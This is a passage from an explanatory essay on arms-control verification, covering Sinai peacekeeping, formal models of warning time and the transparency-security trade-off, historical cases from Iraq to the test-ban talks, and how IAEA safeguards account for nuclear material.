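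The treaty lets the two governments change its security arrangements by mutual consent. After militants began attacking targets in the Sinai, the governments agreed that Egypt could exceed the original limits. The Middle East Institute's *Multinational Force Observers and Sinai Storm* asks how the MFO can monitor limits that both parties have agreed to break, at a time when its central task has become protecting its own personnel.

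In January 2025, *US Congress set to scrutinize Egypt's breach of peace accord* (Kahana, 2025) reported growing concern about Egyptian forces in the Sinai. A critic quoted in Israel Hayom's *Israel's US ambassador on Egyptian military buildup* (2025) claimed that Egypt had tens of thousands of soldiers there and had built roads, bridges and tunnels that could bring in whole divisions within hours. These are Israeli accusations, and the agreed increases make it hard to say how much of the build-up breaks the treaty. If the claim about the divisions is right, an attack would now take less time to prepare, so Israel has less warning time even if monitoring is as good as before.

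Sharp, of the US Congressional Research Service, notes that some Israeli commentators value the force as a symbol of the treaty and of American support, even if it matters less for monitoring. The force was still operating in February 2026, when the MFO (2026) announced Japanese funding to improve its infrastructure.

### Other ways to gain time

States can make a late warning less dangerous by dividing a bargain into small steps, an idea that Jervis takes from Schelling. Suppose that two states split the Stag Hunt with a CD of −7 into ten equal steps, each worth a tenth of the original payoffs, and that a state stops cooperating once the other has cheated. If a state cooperates and its partner cheats at the first step, it gets −0.7 there and 0.2 at each of the other nine, or 1.1 in all. With a faithful partner it gets 4. Defecting from the start would bring 2.1 against a faithful partner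 and 2 against a cheater. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

4p + 1.1(1 − p) ≥ 2.1p + 2(1 − p),

which requires a p of only about 0.32, compared with 0.9 for the undivided bargain. A partner who waits until the tenth step to cheat still leaves the state with 2.9, more than it would have had without any cooperation.

Dividing cooperation into smaller steps works only if the danger can be divided as neatly as the payoffs. In 1974, Israel could give up a strip of desert with little more than UN patrols for protection. The 1975 withdrawal included mountain passes, which could not be given up gradually. It exposed Israel to most of the danger at once, and the two sides needed much more monitoring to make it acceptable.

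Reserves give a state a wider margin because they let it respond faster. Jervis writes that states with "a margin of time and error" need not match a rival's arms in peacetime, because they can mobilise shortly before a war or even after it starts. Americans disagreed about how large their margin was when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

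Reserves can also frighten the other side. A state that keeps the factories and trained crews to rebuild a banned weapon in two months can use them to break the agreement just as quickly, leaving its rival less time to respond. Limits that slow down a violator avoid this problem because they give both sides more time. In the Sinai, an army that had to bring up tanks from behind the limited-force zone could neither attack quickly nor easily hide its preparations. The IAEA's timeliness goals and the concern over Iran's breakout time also depend on how long other states would have to respond. In every case, as Ikle worried, that time protects a state only if it is willing to act.

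### When warning invites attack

Warning also gives a state time to strike first. A government that sees its rival arming, and expects to be weaker once the rival has finished, may prefer to fight now. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study large and rapid shifts in power that result from a state's own military investment. In their model, peace prevails when the investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. If the investment might go unseen, the state may try to finish a weapon before its rival notices. The rival knows this and may attack even without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

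Real monitoring is imperfect, so early warning may be ambiguous, and that could be dangerous. Suppose that a preventive strike leaves the watching state with 0, which is worse than the 2 it would get from an arms race. If it waits, it gets 4 if the rival is innocent and −7 if the rival is guilty. If it expects no further evidence in time, it does better to strike whenever it thinks guilt is more than 36 per cent likely, so it would attack some rivals that were probably innocent.

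A state has less reason to strike when it has time to wait for better evidence. If monitoring has a 36 per cent chance of confirming a real violation early enough for an ordinary response, the state should strike only if it thinks the probability of guilt is above 52 per cent. If that chance is 67 per cent, the threshold rises to 81 per cent. An early alarm that leaves time for checking is therefore less likely to start a war than a late one.

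A longer margin also gives a government more possible responses. It can order an air strike in days, while rearming or organising sanctions may take months. Coe and Vaynman treat invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and counter-arming as equivalent in their model, since all are costly ways to preserve the balance of power. The deterrence that Debs and Monteiro describe may therefore work through a threat to rearm, if there is time to carry it out. Israel did not have that time in October 1973. Kissinger advised its prime minister, Golda Meir, against a pre-emptive strike, and Egyptian troops quickly broke through the defences along the Suez Canal.

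*Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on shifts in power, partly answers the pessimists. Many models of preventive war assume that states know in advance how the balance will change. In the paper's model, states have to estimate the change from present and past capabilities and keep revising their estimates, and war is less common than the other models predict. War still occurs, and uncertainty about a rival's strength is a poor substitute for evidence that the rival is complying.

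Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors can also gather information that makes an attack on the inspected state more effective. The inspected state will know that this access may help another government to strike, as well as giving it time to wait.

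## Why do states refuse inspections that would benefit them?

A government may refuse inspections even when it would gain from the agreement they verify, because access that proves compliance can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and use a formal model to explain why they consider it the main impediment to arms control.

### Two requirements that pull apart

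In the model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or acts against B through war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arms. If an investment fails, B must invest again for another chance. If the investment succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B will use its new strength to demand better terms.

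Without a deal, B arms and keeps inspectors out. It refuses them because inspections would leave it weaker in a war or an arms race, and A would then offer it less. B has no need to hide that it is arming, since A already assumes it is.

Under a deal, B does not arm and A offers better terms in return. In a closed deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites. In an open deal, B also helps, for example by admitting inspectors or allowing overflights. Either kind must meet a transparency requirement, meaning that A must be likely enough to detect cheating for B to prefer compliance. The condition is

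δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

The right side is what B expects to gain from one period of secret arming. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W is the value of B's future once it has armed, V is the value of its future if A catches and punishes it, and δ discounts what happens a period later. On the left, S is the surplus the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward. τ is the probability that monitoring reveals an investment that has not yet succeeded, so λ + τ(1 − λ) is the chance that B's cheating becomes known, either because the arming worked or because A detected it first.

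Suppose δ is 0.95, k is 0.2, W − V is 10 and S is 3. If λ is 0.1, the right side is 0.75 and the left side is 0.285 + 2.565τ, so τ must be at least 0.18. If λ is 0.2, the right side rises to 1.70 and τ must be at least 0.50. So when B can arm twice as fast, A needs nearly three times the chance of detecting it.

An open deal must also meet a security requirement. If monitoring reveals too much, A will gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Suppose A would be tempted to attack if access raised τ above 0.40. With λ at 0.1, the two states can agree on any access that gives a τ between 0.18 and 0.40. With λ at 0.2, A needs a τ of at least 0.50 and B cannot safely allow more than 0.40, so there is no deal, although both would gain from one. In an extended version of the model where both states can arm, an open deal is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either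 state.

B can also break an open deal without hiding it, by expelling the inspectors and then arming. A will respond at once, but it will have lost the chance to attack while the inspectors are still in the country. The deal must therefore be worth enough to B that it prefers to let them stay.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that states with no secrets to lose can always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B can become more transparent until A is satisfied. This depends on their assumption that B achieves little in any one period before A can react. In the illustration, once λ exceeds 0.32, B would cheat even if A were certain to find out a period later.

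How much a state risks by admitting inspectors depends on what else they would see. A country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant plants, has little to hide. The risk is much greater where the army both runs the plants and keeps the government in power. The agreed limit also matters, because a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. A few hidden weapons would change the military balance far more if the other side had none.

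### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. The Council tied the lifting of economic sanctions to Iraq's disarmament and, as the Arms Control Association notes, put the burden of proof on Iraq.

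Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, so the United States could not rely on its own intelligence. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have settled whether Iraq was still hiding weapons work if it had let them go everywhere. But Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide such work, and the security organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

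Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, and investigators then found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them, and there would have been no war.

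*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on recordings of Saddam's meetings, gives a different explanation for most of the 1990s: he doubted that compliance would ever end the sanctions. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons, along with many records that could have proved their destruction. It then admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew. When Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in August 1995, Iraq disclosed far more, but this mainly convinced Western governments that it was good at deception.

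In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In August 1998 Iraq announced it would stop cooperating. The chapter accepts that American demands also threatened Saddam's rule, but finds evidence for this explanation mainly in the later 1990s, especially after 1998.

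In the condition above, if B expects no reward for complying, S is in effect zero for B, and no level of inspection will make compliance worthwhile. Iraq needed to believe that Washington would not use inspections to overthrow Saddam and would let sanctions end, and it had reason to doubt both promises. Fear for Saddam's safety best explains where Iraq obstructed inspectors, but doubt about sanctions better explains why it hid weapons programmes it had already given up. The claim that Iraq would have opened up completely without the trade-off is therefore too strong.

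Both accounts reject the popular theory that Saddam stayed ambiguous to deter Iran. The inspections also achieved more than people generally think. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, UNSCOM and the IAEA got rid of most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities without its full cooperation. But they could not convince Washington that nothing remained.

### Warships and armies between the wars

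In the 1920s and 1930s, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty wrote that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought these unimportant.

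The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. Conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly, and a factory that built airliners could soon build bombers. Other states could verify such limits only by sending inspectors. They knew inspection could work, because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted the system had been effective.

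France insisted on inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, and Britain refused. The Admiralty explained in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that inspections would show France how little Britain had to fight with. The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

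Coe and Vaynman find this comparison useful because the same governments, in the same years, limited the weapons they could count from outside but failed to limit the others. The British fear of disappointing France fits their model less well, since nobody expected France to attack. The treaties also did not stop all cheating. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes Germany and Japan as seeking an advantage by violating their commitments. The naval limits restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, but political changes in both countries eventually led them to abandon the treaties.

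### Two agreements of the Cold War

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that American officials did not want the inspections either, because inspections might reveal details of American warheads.

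The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited US and Soviet missile forces without on-site inspections. By then each side could check compliance with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. Satellites could count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. Better satellites may not be the only reason the two sides could agree. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into having fewer weapons than the United States, but by 1972 it had largely caught up.

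The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It needed inspectors because many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night and evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials believed these would reveal the strengths and weaknesses of their other weapons.

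Some American officials began to worry once they considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics in Washington called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower solution for a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could check for the banned missile while learning very little about the permitted one. The system could miss some violations, but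 the Americans judged that it would detect enough.

The Soviet position changed as well. In August 1986 Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, having concluded that the army was protecting itself from embarrassment more than it was protecting the country. By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was offering more access than the Americans wanted. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgement that the trade-off between transparency and security was mild. The generals had not changed their minds, so the new position also depended on the political leaders' judgement prevailing over theirs.

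### What the cases can prove

All these cases are consistent with the model, but none tests it precisely. Nobody can measure λ, S or the level of access that would tempt an enemy to attack. Coe and Vaynman infer them from what officials wrote, and officials may cite security to hide other motives, as the Soviet generals apparently did. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety rather than at random, so the cases cannot show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

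The comparisons within a period are more convincing than any single case. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where they posed no threat to its military secrets. This is a small piece of evidence that it did not reject inspection on principle.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the superpowers were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* gives a wider gap for August 1960, of 20 visits against three. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, recalled in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that a Soviet minister had asked him about "two or three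 invitational" inspections. The two sides therefore disagreed about more than the number of visits, since an inspector who must wait for an invitation may never reach the right site.

Soviet negotiators regarded compulsory inspection as espionage. A 1963 American government paper, which Coe and Vaynman quote, concluded that the Soviets mainly worried that access might give the Americans more targets and help them strike Soviet nuclear forces.

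According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of verification, who argues that monitoring technology alone cannot determine what counts as "adequate". Evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have known weaknesses and evasion has drawbacks. Politicians then decide which of the remaining risks they can tolerate.

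Suppose seismographs record 35 unexplained tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which sites to visit. Three visits would find the test with a probability of 0.09, and seven with a probability of 0.20. If each period in the earlier illustration lasts a year, seven visits are enough when λ is 0.1, but neither three nor seven is enough when λ is 0.2. Seismologists can estimate how many tremors will remain unexplained, but generals and politicians have to judge whether a few secret tests would change the military balance, and they may disagree about it for years.

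Opponents of a treaty can also use such disagreements to argue against it. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large enough cavity, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig one and keep it secret. Opponents of the test ban emphasised the assumptions that most favoured a cheater, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught. Even the Kennedy administration was divided over how many inspections it needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Western governments were also strict because they feared that a poorly verified ban would set a bad precedent for later agreements, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016).

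Science still influenced the outcome. When the West was demanding at least twelve inspections a year, Time reported that Washington was considering a new policy because of more reassuring scientific studies. The final American figure was much closer to the Soviet one, but not close enough for an agreement.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that the American and British negotiators did not argue and said they would accept a narrower ban without inspection. The treaty of 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. In the model's terms, the superpowers settled for a closed deal after giving up on an open one.

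### Other explanations

Gallagher and several other scholars see domestic politics as the greatest obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections revealed no secrets, a government could settle that disagreement by accepting whatever level of monitoring its most suspicious faction demanded.

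This answer works for a hawk who would support a treaty with enough inspections, but some opponents do not want a treaty at all, and they can demand more access as a way of preventing one. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems in the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1961, along with doubts about verification and competition for public opinion. American governments sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse and look worse for it.

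A state may also refuse a deal because it wants to be stronger than its rival. Maurer shows that governments have often used arms control to gain an advantage, as when Britain and the United States imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan's navy. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it by treaty, which costs less than an arms race, but this depends on the weaker side signing. If the weaker side refuses to accept permanent inferiority, and the stronger side expects to win the race, the two may be in what Oye calls Deadlock, which inspections cannot resolve.

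Disputes over who gains more can block a deal even when both sides would benefit. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that a government that seems eager for arms control may have to make concessions elsewhere to get it. American officials, for instance, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a treaty. The model cannot test this explanation because A makes a single offer in each period and B can only accept or reject it, so there is no haggling that could fail. The INF talks provide some evidence against this explanation, since arguments over inspection delayed the treaty after the two sides had settled the limits.

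Weisiger also thinks that leaders today see little danger in having no agreement, and that this obstacle comes before any question of verification. But seeing little danger also raises the level of verification they need. If leaders value what a deal would save at 1.5 instead of 3, and λ stays at 0.1, the detection probability they need rises from 0.18 to 0.47, which is above the safe limit of 0.40. Inspections that would have been adequate if leaders were more worried are then too weak, even with the same weapons and inspectors.

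States can reduce the trade-off by letting a third party inspect everything it needs to see and report only whether the inspected state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if the inspected state trusts the inspector to keep its secrets and the other side trusts it to report any cheating. The reported use of UNSCOM by American intelligence shows how an inspected state can lose trust that its secrets will be kept. The IAEA has to maintain the trust of both sides.

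## How does the IAEA check the nuclear material a state declares?

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy went much further than the IAEA does. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Each side wanted the other to make itself vulnerable first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

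The IAEA grew out of a smaller proposal that President Eisenhower made in 1953. Under its Statute, which came into force on 29 July 1957, the agency promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensures, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve a military purpose. At first it inspected only what a state had agreed to submit, such as an imported reactor and its fuel. According to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the 1961 rules applied to small reactors, and the Board of Governors extended them to large reactors in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and to fuel factories in 1968. Even then, a state with one reactor under inspection could keep another closed to inspectors.

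### What each side gives and receives

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed this gap for the states that joined it. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. A member without nuclear weapons promises never to make or acquire them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, it also accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The agreement gives the agency both the right and the duty to apply these safeguards.

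In return, the treaty recognises the state's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, material and knowledge. Members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state only under safeguards, so a state that refuses inspection loses access to much of the trade. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers have been slow to do so. A non-nuclear state also gains evidence about its neighbours, which have to accept the same inspections.

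The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States qualify. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help non-nuclear states get them, but they do not have to accept inspections, because safeguards check that a state is not turning nuclear material into bombs, and the treaty allows these five to have them. Other countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so all five powers have volunteered some civilian plants or material for safeguards. The IAEA chooses which of these to inspect.

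A comprehensive agreement leaves some material outside routine checks. The full accounting rules apply only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or enrich, so they do not cover mines. A state may also, after making an arrangement with the IAEA, withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as powering a submarine.

### How much material, and how soon?

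A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA calls enriched uranium low enriched if the share is below 20 per cent and high enriched if it is 20 per cent or more. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. High enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium count as direct-use material, because a state can make a bomb from them without further enrichment or time in a reactor.

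The model agreement that the Board approved in 1971 aims for timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, but it gave no figures. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of experts worked on the numbers for several years and in 1977 submitted proposed goals for the quantity of material, the detection time, the detection probability and the rate of false alarms. The group offered these goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

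A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It includes what the state would lose in converting the material and shaping the parts, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. The table takes its quantities and conversion times from the 2022 glossary and its timeliness goals from the previous edition, as quoted by Cochran.

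| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, fuel mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
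| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The order of the goals reflects how long each material takes to convert. A state with plutonium metal only has to cast and machine it. A state with plutonium oxide must first convert it chemically to metal. Used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding, and they must separate the plutonium before they can make metal. Low enriched uranium has to go through an enrichment plant, and natural uranium has to go through either an enrichment plant or a reactor.

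In estimating conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested all the other parts of the bomb. It makes these assumptions because it cannot rule out that the plants exist. The estimates leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. To check that nobody has suddenly removed a significant quantity, they would visit a plutonium store about once a month and a pond of used fuel about every three months. In the edition Cochran quotes, longer goals could apply to a state if the IAEA had concluded that the state had no undeclared material or activities. The agency now plans its inspections state by state.

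### A year at a fuel plant

A hypothetical plant in a state without nuclear weapons mixes plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make reactor fuel. It starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, including 100 cans that hold 1 kg each.

The IAEA's work on a plant begins before construction. Since the Board changed the rules in 1992, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Previously it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The state describes the layout, the expected flows of material and the accounting procedures. Inspectors visit during construction to check that the plant matches the drawings, because an extra pipe is easier to find before the walls are finished. The IAEA keeps the right to check the design until it has confirmed that the state has permanently taken the plant out of use.

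The IAEA uses the plant's design to divide it into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves and inventory what remains. If a step in the process involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without seeing the machinery.

During the year, the operator weighs and analyses each batch and records every movement. The state's nuclear authority reports changes in the inventory to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. Most of the measurements therefore come from the party under inspection, and the inspectors test them.

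Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a plutonium plant, but they may make some routine visits without warning. The model agreement limits how many inspector-days the agency can spend at each plant in a year. For a plutonium plant, the limit is 30 × √L, where L is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, but the limit is never below 450. For a plant that handles 1,000 kg a year, it is about 950 inspector-days, or two to three inspectors on an average day. For a reactor, it is 50.

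On a visit, the inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count the cans and measure some of them. Plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. A detector around a can counts neutrons that arrive almost together, and the inspectors use this count to estimate how much plutonium is inside without opening the can. They also measure gamma rays to identify which isotopes are present. For greater accuracy, they send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, where chemists dissolve and analyse them.

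### Continuity of knowledge

Measuring every can on every visit would take a long time and expose inspectors to radiation. The IAEA therefore tries to maintain continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record of where verified material is and whether anyone has touched it. If the record shows that nobody has opened or replaced a can since inspectors measured it, the old measurement still holds.

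Inspectors use seals to detect whether anyone has opened a closed container or room, though a seal can't keep anyone out. Some seals are simple devices with a unique number and distinctive markings, which inspectors remove and replace. Others run a fibre-optic loop through the lid and record electronically each time the loop is opened or closed. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, because someone could cut through the back of the box and leave the seal intact.

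Cameras cover places where material moves, and radiation detectors can register nuclear material passing through a doorway. In some plants these instruments run for months without an inspector and, if the state allows it, send encrypted data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The instruments must also authenticate the data so that an operator can't pass off old pictures as new ones.

A break in the record can have an innocent cause, such as a worker breaking a seal in an emergency or a lamp failing in front of a camera. Inspectors then measure the material again and, if none is missing, restart the record. Remeasuring is harder when the material is used fuel in a welded container, which is hard to reopen. For such material, the IAEA normally uses two separate methods to maintain the record, in case one fails.

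### How many cans should inspectors measure?

Suppose that the inspectors want to verify the 100 cans of plutonium. To divert 8 kg, the state would have to empty at least eight of them and perhaps fill them with something else. If the inspectors choose n cans at random from a total of N, they miss any particular emptied can with a probability of 1 − n/N. They miss all r of the emptied cans with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the risk of failure they are willing to accept, and solving for n gives the formula the IAEA uses:

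n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

With N = 100, r = 8 and β = 0.1, the result is 25.01. The IAEA rounds up, so the inspectors would measure 26 cans. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, since an exact calculation shows that measuring 25 cans would already give a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. The inspectors can leave the other 74 cans unmeasured, provided the operator cannot predict which ones they will choose.

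The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent as its low, medium and high levels. For these cans, these levels would require samples of 3, 9 and 26. Even the low level can deter a patient government that expects a response.

A state could also take a little from many cans. If it removed half the plutonium from 16 cans, the formula would require a sample of only 14, but the inspectors' instrument would have to tell a half-empty can from a full one. If it took 80 g from every can, any can the inspectors chose would be short, but only by 8 per cent. Inspectors therefore check many items with a quick method that detects large shortfalls and a few with a precise method that detects small ones.

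The instrument can also miss empty cans. If it detects only 80 per cent of them, the chance that a sample of 25 exposes the diversion falls from 91 per cent to 84 per cent.

### Material unaccounted for

Counting and sampling work well for sealed cans, but most of this plant's plutonium is powder that moves through machines. Some sticks to pipes and filters, and some leaves as scrap or waste. Usually once a year, the operator clears out as much as possible and takes stock. The inspectors verify the results, and the state reports the balance within 30 days. The central figure is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

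MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose the plant started the year with 400 kg of plutonium, received 1,000 kg, shipped 900 kg and ended with 497 kg. The MUF is 400 + 1,000 − 900 − 497, or 3 kg. For a store of sealed items, a MUF other than zero would point to a mistake or an undeclared removal. For loose material, some difference is normal because no measurement is exact. The MUF can even be negative, which makes it look as if the plant gained plutonium.

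The IAEA checks whether the difference between the recorded and measured amounts, called material unaccounted for (MUF), is larger than measurement error can explain. It expects an error of about 0.5 per cent in the balance of a plutonium fuel plant. For 1,000 kg that is 5 kg, so a MUF of 3 kg is within the expected error. At a plant that reprocesses used fuel, where the plutonium is in hot, radioactive solutions, the expected error is 1 per cent.

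A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, its yearly balance has a standard deviation of 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should raise an alarm only when the material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of triggering that alarm, the true loss must exceed this threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. Accounting alone therefore reliably reveals only losses above about 260 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

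If the state takes a single significant quantity during the year, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 per cent to about 6. The IAEA generally wants fewer false alarms than in this example, and gives 1 per cent as a typical false-alarm rate. At that rate, the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect rises to about 320 kg.

The expected measurement errors date from the 1970s, and a modern plant may measure more accurately. But even with an error of 0.5 per cent, the reprocessing plant could still lose about 130 kg before accounting was likely to reveal it. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the original probabilities, it would need an error of 0.03 per cent.

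The operator can also draw up balances more often. A monthly balance at this plant covers about 670 kg, with a standard deviation of 6.7 kg, so it could reveal a sudden loss of about 22 kg. This leaves out the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium is inside the running machines. How much monthly balances help to detect slow losses depends on the kind of error. If the twelve monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the yearly total has a standard deviation of 23 kg. If one badly calibrated scale reads slightly wrong all year, the errors add up, and the standard deviation is 80 kg again.

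A state could also falsify its records so that the plant's books balance. It might remove plutonium but continue to list it, or overstate how much left as waste. The plant's own MUF would then look normal. To catch this, inspectors must compare their measurements with the operator's and calculate their own estimate of MUF. The quality of the IAEA's own measurements therefore limits what accounting can detect.

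### What other measures add

To divert plutonium from a reprocessing plant, someone has to carry or pump it out of the building. Cameras and radiation detectors may record this however large the measurement error is. Suppose that a state needs 20 trips to remove 8 kg, and that each trip has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a monitor. The chance that at least one trip sets off a monitor is 88 per cent, compared with a 6 per cent chance that the yearly balance reveals the loss. The 10 per cent is invented, and nobody can calculate such a figure as confidently as the error of a scale. A state that found a blind spot could also use it on every trip. Inspectors therefore need to know the plant's design, because monitors are useful only if they cover every way out.

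Large plutonium plants may have inspectors present all the time. For the plant that handles 8,000 kg, the formula allows nearly 2,700 inspection days a year, enough for seven inspectors every day. The inspectors can watch important operations and ask about an unusual reading while the operator can still explain it.

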